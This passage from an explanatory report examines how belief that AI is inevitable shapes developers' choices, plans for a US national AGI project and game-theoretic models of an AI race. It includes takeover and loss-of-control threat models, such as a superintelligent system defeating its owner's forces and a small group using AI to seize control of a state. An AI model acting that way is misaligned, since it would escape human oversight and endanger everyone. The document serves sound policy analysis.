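Other parts of the same hearings were about beating China. Dally wanted to preserve the American lead, and Senator Chris Coons wanted AI that would strengthen open societies against the values of the Chinese Communist Party. Leach argues that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to rule out slowing AI down. The transcripts are consistent with that, but they cannot show that belief in inevitability produced the desire to beat China, only that both were expressed in the same hearings, often by different people.

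### What the developers wrote

The clearest written example of this belief turning effort toward winning the race is an email that Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, sent to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman wrote that he had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". OpenAI launched that December with Altman and Musk as co-chairs, and the email later became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against the company.

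Earlier the same year, Altman had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and that governments should regulate it. In the email, he still promised that the new project would support all regulation. But between the winter and the end of the year, he shifted his main effort from warning about the technology to building it, and the reason he gave in private was that someone would build it anyway.

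Other exhibits show how the founders thought about winning. In September 2017, while they were negotiating over a for-profit company, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and fellow founder Greg Brockman. He warned that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI company DeepMind, could create an AGI dictatorship. Sutskever shared that worry, and for the same reason thought it was a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator.

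The founders had started OpenAI to keep the wrong people from getting AGI first. Two years later, they were asking whether those people included one of the founders. They assumed that AGI could put one person in control, but disagreed about whom they could trust to get close to having that control.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020. In early 2025 their chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. The group had noticed that AI systems improved predictably with more data and computing power, and expected the technology to have enormous effects on the economy and national security. They thought somebody had to build it the right way, and that OpenAI's leaders did not take this seriously enough.

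In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) adds the threat of rivals. He writes that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The argument about rivals is inevitability reasoning, since it assumes that somebody worse would build the same thing if Anthropic didn't. The argument about benefits doesn't need that assumption, because someone who thinks AI could cure most major diseases within a decade, as Amodei does, has a reason to build it whether or not anybody else will.

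The belief did not always make Anthropic race, either. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held back its first model, Claude, for about six months shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The founders were unsure how safe it was and whether they wanted to be the ones to start a race. He thought the delay had real commercial costs. By September 2026 he was calling for the whole industry to slow down.

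The most candid statement comes from Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek who writes kernels, the low-level code that makes a model's calculations run fast on its chips. In September 2026 he published a post on his personal blog, which *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates at length. He expected AI to match him at writing kernels within six months to a year. He thought that even if he slacked off or sabotaged the training of DeepSeek's models, other companies' models would still improve and end his career. When everyone was so fixated on destroying themselves, he wrote, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too".

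By itself, this is Glover's "someone else will" argument. It explains why quitting would not save Liu's job, but not why he should spend his remaining time as an expert building his replacement. Liu has another argument for doing that. He thinks AI could lead either to abundance for everyone or to a world where a few companies keep the best systems for themselves, as in the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*. He does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share what they build, and compares Anthropic controlling AGI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. DeepSeek gives its models away, and he hopes this "can pull the world back a little".

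Liu therefore meets all three conditions for competing. He thinks the winner is undecided, cares a great deal who it is, and believes his work could help. He also fears Anthropic much as Amodei fears authoritarian governments, so each cites the side he fears as a reason to keep building.

The comparison with Hitler attracted most of the attention. Park Jeong-min (2026) reported on the Korean news site iNews24 that the post drew more than 100,000 views in two days, and that Liu then added that he had not set out to write about how unlikeable Anthropic was. That makes it harder to know how much weight he gave to his second argument. He may have mainly had the argument about his career in mind.

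### A reason or an excuse?

All of these people had other reasons to build AI. AI can make its builders rich and famous, and many of them find it fascinating. They might have done the same work whatever they believed about the future, and talk of inevitability may only make the work easier to defend.

Their own words give this objection some support. In his 2015 email, Altman suggested that the people on the project should get start-up-like pay if it succeeded. In the 2017 email, Sutskever, who knew Altman far better than any outside critic does, told him that he and Brockman did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. Liu plainly loves his craft, and Amodei had worked on AI at other companies for years before he helped found Anthropic. A wish to keep AI out of the wrong hands can explain why Amodei started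 a new company, but probably not why he entered the field.

Some people also seem to use the argument because it suits them. Leach points out that industry witnesses told the Senate both that AI was unstoppable and that heavy regulation would stall it. Someone who believed the first claim would have little reason to fear the second, unless they meant that regulation would stop only American companies. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, reports often hearing that America should slow down but cannot because China won't. He says that people around the AI industry have told him countless times that they are not experts on China, and then defended American strategy by citing what China will do. People whose work really depended on that premise would probably have looked into it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* grants that some advocates of the race story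 are true believers, but says that others want government contracts, looser regulation or returns on their investments.

Psychological research suggests how someone could sincerely come to hold such a belief. Kay and colleagues review studies in which people rated how likely and how desirable various events were, with average correlations between the two ratings of 0.40 to 0.54. People may like what they expect, as in the election experiment, or expect what they would like. Somebody who badly wants to see AGI could overestimate how certain it is without noticing. The review also describes research showing that people invent new reasons for choices they have already made, especially when the choices turn out badly. A developer who has spent ten years on a technology that now looks dangerous would probably be prone to this.

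Still, the objection does not explain everything. Altman wrote his email in private, months before OpenAI existed, so he was not defending a decision he had already made or managing the company's image. But he was trying to interest Musk, who was very rich and already feared what Google might do with AI, so he had a motive to put it that way. Anthropic's delay of Claude is better evidence of sincerity, because it cost the company money. It is evidence that the founders sincerely worried about safety and racing, but it does not show that they would have stayed out of the field if they had thought AI was preventable.

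If inevitability is a real reason for competing, at least some developers who came to believe that governments could stop AI would change what they do, whereas if it is only an excuse, they would carry on and find another. Nobody has reported seeing enough developers change their minds in this way to judge which is right. From the available evidence, the belief probably affects where people build and how hard they push more than whether they want to build at all. The best evidence for a larger effect comes from one person, Altman in 2015.

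### Who competes and who gives up

The people who redirect their effort seem to be mostly those with the money, skill or office to affect the outcome. Altman could recruit researchers, Musk could pay them, and Liu can write code that few others can. In RAND's survey, people who were more familiar with AI applications cared more about American leadership in AI, even after RAND adjusted for sex, age and education. But they were no more worried about Chinese leadership than other respondents, so their interest may come more from what AI could bring than from fear of who might win.

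The same person can also move between competing and giving up as the odds change. Musk left OpenAI's board in early 2018. That December he emailed the other founders that without a dramatic change in its resources, the company's chance of being relevant next to Google was "0%. Not 1%". He wrote that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately or they should forget it. He still believed that AGI would come and that it mattered who built it, but he no longer believed that OpenAI could win. In 2023, when the field looked more open, he founded his own AI company.

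Most of the public neither competes nor entirely gives up. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 56 per cent of adults thought that nobody should ever develop expert-level AI, or that nobody should do so until people had confirmed that they could control it and make it safe. This group showed some signs of disengagement. Three in ten had never used an AI tool, and its members were more likely than others to seek no information about AI and to trust nobody for guidance on its safety. Their opinions were firm, but telling a pollster that one supports a pause takes little effort, and the survey included no question about whether respondents had done anything to bring one about.

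Some people also leave despite having every means to compete, as Jacob Coxon did when leaving Anthropic in September 2026. It is hard to know how many do, because most of the evidence about motives comes from people who stayed in the field or founded companies in it. For example, an engineer who read the situation in 2015 exactly as Altman did, but decided to work on something else, would have had no reason to write to Elon Musk about it.

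## How has the belief shaped plans for national AI projects?

A national AI project is a state-led or state-backed programme to build advanced AI before rivals do. Its advocates often compare it with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A government that decides to win the race can do things a founder can't, such as classify research, ration chips and order rival firms to cooperate.

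Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the OpenAI team that worked on controlling superhuman systems, made the best-known case for a national AI project in his June 2024 essay series, Situational Awareness. American officials now repeat the series' winner-takes-all argument but mostly leave out its argument about safety.

### A lead to spend on safety

Aschenbrenner expected AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence by 2030. A state with superintelligence would in effect have billions of automated scientists. He thought it could make a century of military progress in under a decade by setting them to work on weapons.

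He used the Gulf War of 1991 to show what such a gap means in combat. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, well dug in and about as numerous as the American-led coalition, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

The war showed that a lead of some decades in weapons can be decisive, but not that a lead of a year or two in AI would become a lead of decades in weapons. A country would still have to test the new weapons and manufacture them in quantity. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, while China has them. Aschenbrenner answers that robot factories would solve the manufacturing problem, and that drones, hacking and missile defence would overcome even a nuclear deterrent. All this is conjecture about technology that did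 not exist when he wrote, and he concedes that unknown frictions could slow it down.

Aschenbrenner also had to show that America could lose, because many people in 2024 thought American export controls on chips had left China unable to compete. He argued that Chinese firms could already make adequate AI chips, at perhaps two or three times the cost for the same performance. In a decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, so it might build the largest data centres faster. China lacked America's better algorithms, which he expected to be worth as much as a tenfold advantage in computing power, but he thought Chinese spies could easily steal them.

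His argument about safety separates this from ordinary national rivalry. He expected the most dangerous period to be the intelligence explosion, when AI systems would be improving faster than people could check them. The leading project might need to pause for six months during that period to make sure its systems were under control. A project with a two-year lead would still be 18 months ahead after the pause, but one with a two-month lead would fall four months behind, so it probably would not pause. Someone who worries mainly about loss of control therefore has a reason to want one side well ahead.

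The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out two things. A crash programme adds to the lead only if the rival does not speed up in response. And a government that has spent years and vast sums getting ahead, because it thinks a few months could be decisive, will find it hard to give up six months of its lead.

Aschenbrenner called the alternative, an international safety treaty, "fanciful", and contrasted it with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s. Those left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so a country that secretly built some more would have gained little. But if a few months' lead in AGI were decisive, a country that secretly broke a treaty could become dominant. He wanted the United States to offer rivals a deal once it was clear that America would win. They would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules in return for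 a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference.

### Predicting the project

In the next chapter, *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner also treats a government AGI project as inevitable, and predicts that some form of it will be under way by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, the leading companies would "voluntarily" merge their efforts, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars. He doesn't think this requires nationalisation, because the companies might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

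He argues that companies could not manage alone. No private firm could protect its models from a determined Chinese intelligence service, and no chief executive should have sole command of what might be the most powerful weapon in existence. He also argues that decisions during an intelligence explosion would be more like wartime decisions than regulatory ones, with officials judging from ambiguous evidence whether to delay a training run while a rival caught up.

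Aschenbrenner says that he would almost never favour heavy government involvement in an industry, and writes of the need for it, "I wish it weren't this way". But because he thinks the project is coming, he concludes that it should start early and that people should be working out how to make it competent. The belief again redirects effort, this time toward shaping an institution. Unlike the Marxists whom Cohen criticised for acting as midwives, he wants people to think about the design.

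Aschenbrenner's prediction is less certain than he makes it sound. Governments probably will step in if superintelligence looks close, but they could do so by licensing, inspecting or stopping the companies instead of joining a race. He expects a crash programme because he assumes that officials will see the matter as he does. The legal site Lawfare pointed out in 2024 that he was raising money for an investment fund based on the same thesis, so he too stood to profit from the belief.

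*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attacks Aschenbrenner's claim that he is only describing the future. It argues that telling Americans their national survival depends on winning makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. The essay draws on the scholar Nathan Sears, who thought governments had failed to remove several existential threats in the twentieth century because they treated these threats as dangers to the nation rather than to humanity.

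### A coalition of democracies

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposed a looser arrangement that he called an "entente", a term he took from RAND. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* describes it as an informal coalition of democracies that would work closely with private AI companies to gain a clear advantage. The coalition would control the supply chain, build quickly, and keep chips and chip-making machines from authoritarian states. It would then offer those states the benefits of AI to persuade them to stop competing. Amodei wanted democracies "to set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world".

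Aschenbrenner also wanted allies, but under a more formal agreement. His model was the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. He would bring in Britain for Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their part in making chips, and other NATO countries for their industry. Such a coalition could restrain its strongest member, at least if its members kept the promise of mutual consent.

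The coalition is based on the same belief as the national project. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that humanity is entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable".

Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, calls this picture of good democracies holding off bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic". It objects that the main beneficiary would be the American military, under a president who, it says, had just invaded a sovereign country. The objection matters even to someone who does not share the magazine's politics, because the value of winning depends on who governs the winning country when it wins, and nobody can know that years in advance. The earlier worked example left this out by giving a win for one's own side a fixed score of 100.

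The physicist Max Tegmark makes a different objection in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He argues that the strategy is against America's own security interests, whatever one thinks of China, because companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, and whoever finishes first would lose along with everyone else. Amodei and Aschenbrenner can reply that the lead is meant to provide time to solve the control problem. Whether it would provide enough depends on how long the problem takes to solve, since a two-year lead would be no use if the solution takes twenty years.

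### What the American government did

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published its *2024 Report to Congress*. The first of the report's ten key recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, though they were approving 32 recommendations at once, on subjects as varied as biotechnology and duties on cheap parcels.

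The Commission asked Congress for the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also asked for AI equipment to get a "DX rating", the Pentagon's highest priority rating. Suppliers have to fill orders with this rating before any others. Like Aschenbrenner's plan, the Commission's would have paid companies to do the work and given them priority for parts.

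One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, explained the reasoning to Axios (2025), saying that AGI seemed to be "the direction that everyone is headed" and that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover there. He did not discuss whether everyone had to head that way. He said the Commission had more or less left it to the executive branch to decide how the project would work.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, declared that America was competing for global dominance in AI. But it left the development of advanced models to private companies rather than proposing a national project. Its main measures were to loosen regulation, speed up the building of data centres and sell American AI to allies.

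US officials have kept using the Manhattan Project comparison as a slogan. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. That November, President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which the order compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition.

The Genesis Mission is a science programme, led by the Energy Department, that aims to use AI to speed up research in other fields, not to build AGI. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it by July 2026 and had chosen 278 projects from over 5,000 applications. Although that is a lot of money for science, it is very little for a crash programme. According to Aschenbrenner's work, cited in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational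 Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, the Manhattan and Apollo programmes each took about 0.4 per cent of American GDP at their peaks, which would be around $100 billion a year today. Even if the agencies spent the whole $5 billion in one year, it would be about a twentieth of that.

In June 2026 Trump said that the government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, links the suggestion to unease about AI among Trump's own voters and to a similar idea from the socialist senator Bernie Sanders. Trump talked about making "them" partners in a revolution. He does not seem to have meant it as a step towards a state project. A government can own shares in a company to give the public some of the profits without directing what the company builds.

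The nearest thing to a central AI body is the "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The name is misleading, because Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new label for AI in general. The Force is a committee that reports to the president and his chief of staff. Its announced tasks include talking to consumers, religious organisations and AI companies,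 but not building anything.

Aschenbrenner's deadline is still more than a year away, so he may yet be right. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, as officials began to ask whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. But in September 2026 Trump was blaming warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces". A week before announcing the Force, he hosted company executives at the White House. By his account, they signed a voluntary accord there, which in effect leaves the companies to police themselves and does not come close to merging them.

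### "Whoever wins AI wins"

American officials speak of AI as a race with a single winner, but they have not embraced the idea of a single national project as fully. In July 2026, Prokerala's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026) quoted the president as saying that whoever was number one would "really win the race", and that America was "substantially number one". In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman publicly backed the call. When a reporter asked Trump about it the next day, he said that America was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

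Bessent had gone further a few days earlier at an event held by the news site Breitbart. He said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China came out on top, and that if it pulled away on AI "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). CNN Chile's *Estados Unidos* (2026) also reports his argument that even America's huge military budget would no longer be enough to protect the country.

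These statements express the claim that the winner will dominate, but they are less clear about whether anyone could prevent the race. Trump and Bessent feared that America could slow AI down and that China would then overtake America. This is narrower than the belief that nobody can slow AI down, because it would no longer be a reason to race if China agreed to slow down too. Unless that happens, it has the same practical effect. The speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, took a milder form of this view, wanting "some guardrails" but not if they meant losing America's edge over China.

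Aschenbrenner wanted America to have a lead partly so that it could use some of it for safety. Trump says that America has a substantial lead, but when people who build the technology asked to use some of it that way, he cited the lead as a reason to carry on. If the lead is as large as he says, Aschenbrenner's safety argument should have applied. Trump's response counts against assuming that whoever gains a lead will use it for caution, though one exchange with reporters doesn't settle how a government would behave during an intelligence explosion.

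Despite this language, Bessent announced in November 2026 that the US and Chinese governments had set up a dialogue on "super intelligence". According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), they plan to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and to communicate about serious incidents. Neither side promised to slow down. The dialogue is compatible with what Bessent said in September, because a country that wants to beat its rival can also want to hear about the rival's accidents.

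### One project or several?

Someone could accept that democracies must win and still doubt that they should merge their efforts into one project. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought compared a single project with several on racing, security and the concentration of power.

There are arguments both ways on whether a single Western AI project would reduce racing. It would end the competition between Western companies, so it could slow down without being overtaken by a domestic rival. But it might also alarm China into a bigger effort. Pooling chips and researchers could lengthen the Western lead, but bureaucracy and the loss of competition could shorten it.

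They were also unsure whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer points of entry to guard and could call on the intelligence services, but it would be a more attractive target, and a government could help several companies improve their security without merging them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company and that things cannot go on as they are. It also warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure. The risk of theft is therefore a stronger argument for improving security than for merging the companies.

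Hadshar and Davidson leaned, tentatively, against centralising Western AI development in one project, mainly because they worried about concentrated power. When there are several projects, companies check one another and the government checks them all. Whoever controlled a single project would control all the most capable AI in the West, and a small group might use it to seize control of the state.

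Aschenbrenner sees the same danger in private companies. He thinks that a chief executive with a private superintelligence could overthrow the government, and asks readers to imagine Elon Musk in final command of the nuclear arsenal. He argues that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American state, while the special governance arrangements at AI companies failed the first time anyone tested them. He also wants the Senate to confirm the national project's leading officials.

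Aschenbrenner's nuclear comparison is less reassuring than he suggests, because the US president has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Gibbons, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, agrees that the comparison usefully shows the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person. Members of Congress have tried to limit the president's authority, and polls find that most Americans are uncomfortable with it. Some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch. If superintelligence went into the same chain of command as US nuclear weapons, one elected person could hold the power that Aschenbrenner does not want one executive to have. Voters can remove a president, but perhaps not quickly enough, and perhaps not if the president has superintelligence to help.

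Gibbons also thinks the comparison is misleading about where the harm would come from. A nuclear weapon kills people when a government launches it, but an AI model may do harm long after a company releases it to the public, when somebody uses it to attack a power grid or develop a pathogen. She quotes two experts who point out that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to this kind of public release. A secret laboratory under military guard would do little about models that millions of people already use. Aschenbrenner could answer that his project concerns the most advanced systems, and that civilian uses would remain in private hands. In that case the country also needs a policy for released models, and a president who thinks of AI as a bomb may not understand why.

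Some people have tried to make a centralized AGI project safer in case it happens anyway. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) sets out four priorities and seven safety features for a scenario in which the American government takes direct control of AGI development. This modestly redirects effort from the question of whether to have the project to how to run it.

### Would rivals let it finish?

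The most direct argument against a Manhattan Project for AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. It argues that rivals could detect such a project because satellites can see the huge data centres it would need. A state that expected the project to leave it permanently at America's mercy would try to stop it, first with spies and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps with missiles.

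A small example with invented numbers shows why the belief in a single winner makes this worse. Suppose a rival government scores permanent subordination at minus 100, and the crisis that would follow an attack on American data centres at minus 20. It thinks an attack would stop the project half the time. If p is the chance that the project will otherwise succeed and dominate it, attacking is better than waiting by

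0.5 × 100 × p − 20 = 50p − 20

So the rival attacks once p is above 40 per cent. If it scored losing the race at only minus 30, the figure would be 15p − 20, and the rival would not attack even if it were sure to lose. The more firmly both sides believe the winner will dominate, the stronger the case looks for the project in Washington and for sabotage in Beijing. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman develop a related argument with game theory in *The Manhattan Trap*.

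Aschenbrenner wrote that there would be a big incentive to disable an enemy's data centres before that enemy pulled ahead, and that the project would have to defend its own against outright attack. In the example, protection that cut the chance of a successful attack from a half to a fifth would change the sum to 20p − 20, which is never above zero. A threat of retaliation would work similarly, by making the crisis more damaging. These replies have some force, particularly since attacking a nuclear-armed country is extraordinarily dangerous. But a defender has to protect the power lines and the chip supply as well as the buildings, and may not know whom to retaliate against if the sabotage is hidden.

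The objection also applies to private companies. A rival that feared American superintelligence would have the same reason to sabotage OpenAI's data centres as the Pentagon's. With a national project, though, the state announces that it means to win, so the rival would find it harder to believe that the systems are only for business.

Hendrycks and his co-authors still want America to compete. They want it to keep its strength in chips and military AI, and to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists. They think fear of sabotage could discourage every state from making a sudden bid for superintelligence, much as fear of retaliation discourages nuclear attack. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". For it to work, each government would have to judge roughly how close the others were. Governments can count each other's nuclear missiles, but they may not be able to see an advance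 in algorithms. A government that misjudged could attack a project that was no threat, or wait until it was too late.

Aschenbrenner hoped his deal would prevent such an attack. He would offer it once America was clearly going to win, which is also when p is highest. The rival would have to accept a promise of non-interference from a country that could soon break it without consequences.

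## What do mathematical models of an AI race say about such beliefs?

In the earlier example of someone choosing between prevention and winning, the rival's effort was fixed. A real rival is making the same calculation, so each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone.

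### Two games that look alike

People who say that nobody can stop the AI race usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised this game at RAND in 1950, and it is named for a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. In this version, the players are two countries and the scores are invented. Each cell lists country 1's score first and country 2's second.

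| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Country 1 races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If country 2 holds back, country 1 scores 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If country 2 races, country 1 scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So country 1 should race either way, and so should country 2. They end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both holding back. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, and reassurance doesn't help, because a country certain that its rival will hold back still gains by racing.

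In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, reassurance does help. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence has this structure, and illustrate it with these scores:

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| Country 1 races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

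(Katzke and Futerman print the 0 and the 2 the other way round. On the usual reading that would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did, which is not the game they describe.)

Racing alone now scores 2, far less than the 10 from mutual restraint. A country that expects restraint will hold back, and a country that expects a race will race, so there are two equilibria. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is better when

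10p > 2p + (1 − p)

which means that p must exceed one ninth, or about 11 per cent. But this low figure depends on the 0. It puts being left behind only one point below a shared race. Someone who believed that the loser would be at the winner's mercy might score it at minus 8, and would then need to be 53 per cent confident in the rival.

Both tables have the same rows and columns, so the scores alone determine which game the countries are playing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, works out where one game turns into the other. Suppose that a world where nobody builds superintelligence scores zero, winning scores W, and doom scores minus D. Whoever builds it loses control with probability q. A country that races while its rival holds back can expect

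(1 − q)W − qD

If this is above zero, the country would rather race alone than share in restraint, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The game becomes a trust dilemma when the value falls below zero, which happens once q passes W/(W + D). For someone who thinks doom is as bad as winning is good, the danger has to reach 50 per cent before restraint becomes stable. For someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad, 10 per cent is enough, and at 99 times as bad, 1 per cent is.

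The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose, because a country whose rival is holding back cannot lose the race. Fear of losing therefore gives a country no reason to break a truce it trusts. It only raises the amount of trust the country needs, as in the change from 11 to 53 per cent.

### Trading safety for speed

Countries and companies can also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice, and most later work on the subject cites it.

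"Racing to the Precipice" models n teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

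A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the team's enmity towards the others. Teams don't mind who wins when e is 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. The maximum capability, μ, measures how much skill counts compared with cutting corners. When μ is small, a careless team can easily beat a more skilled one.

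Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. They all choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, because either AI works with probability s and the difference between the two successes is e. The cut therefore gains the team εse/μ. It also makes the team's own AI more dangerous by ε, which matters only if the team wins, so it costs ε/n. In equilibrium the two are equal:

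se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

The teams choose complete safety if μ/(en) is greater than 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s, where s is the level of safety they choose. More teams (n) or more enmity (e) makes s smaller.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everybody's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when μ is 2:

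| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, knowing teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak compensates by taking less care. When every team's capability is public, the leader can see how close the runner-up is and sets its safety level at its lead divided by enmity, so it is careful only when its lead is comfortable. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster.

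The pattern has exceptions. When μ is 1 and two teams have an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, but 42 per cent if both capabilities are public. Adding teams can also lower the risk slightly. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot (μ = 5, with an enmity of 0.5), going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

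Teams in this model can't decline to build AI, and one of them always wins, so they decide only how careful to be. In effect, Armstrong and colleagues describe people who have already accepted that the technology is coming. Those people may still take every precaution if there are only two teams and neither knows anything about their capabilities. The enmity term represents how bad they believe losing would be, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 triples the risk of disaster for five teams with the same lack of knowledge.

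### The case against its own assumptions

Katzke and Futerman start from the beliefs that motivate a national project. They grant that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, understand this, and care above all about survival. They argue that anyone who accepts these assumptions should fear the race itself.

A rival might attack the project before it is finished, as Hendrycks and his co-authors also warn. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the project might avoid an attack, and each weakens the case for racing. The rival might not realise what superintelligence means, but then there is no race to win. The project might stay secret, but its data centres would probably reveal it. Or the rival might hold off because it expects to win, but then the race is close and the leader has no spare months to work on safety.

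The next danger is that the owner loses control of the system. A decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in capability, which would also leave the least time to develop ways of controlling the system. A system that could defeat the armed forces of every great power could also defeat its owner's. Even if the owner kept control, power would still be concentrated in the way that worried Hadshar and Davidson.

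A more decisive prize therefore makes the race more dangerous, and two governments that see this would both prefer mutual restraint. This is a good argument against assuming a prisoner's dilemma, but it is weaker as a proof of a trust dilemma, because Katzke and Futerman say that any non-negligible chance of disaster is enough to make both sides prefer restraint. By the formula in the LessWrong post, a 5 per cent chance is enough only if disaster is more than 19 times as bad as winning is good. A government that cares only about survival may well judge disaster to be that bad, but one that also wants the prize may not.

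In another example, a survival-minded government races. Suppose America thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. Suppose it also considers Chinese dominance no better than a loss of control. America then builds, because 10 per cent is the smaller risk. Such a government builds whenever it thinks its rival's chance of building, if it holds back, is higher than its own chance of losing control. If America put the chance of China building at 5 per cent, it would hold back.

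Someone who is certain that the rival will build should therefore race at any level of danger short of certain ruin. The earlier worked example gave the same result when a year of prevention had no chance of working. A race can be self-defeating because both sides would do better by holding back together, even though neither would do better by holding back alone.

### Four outcomes for two countries

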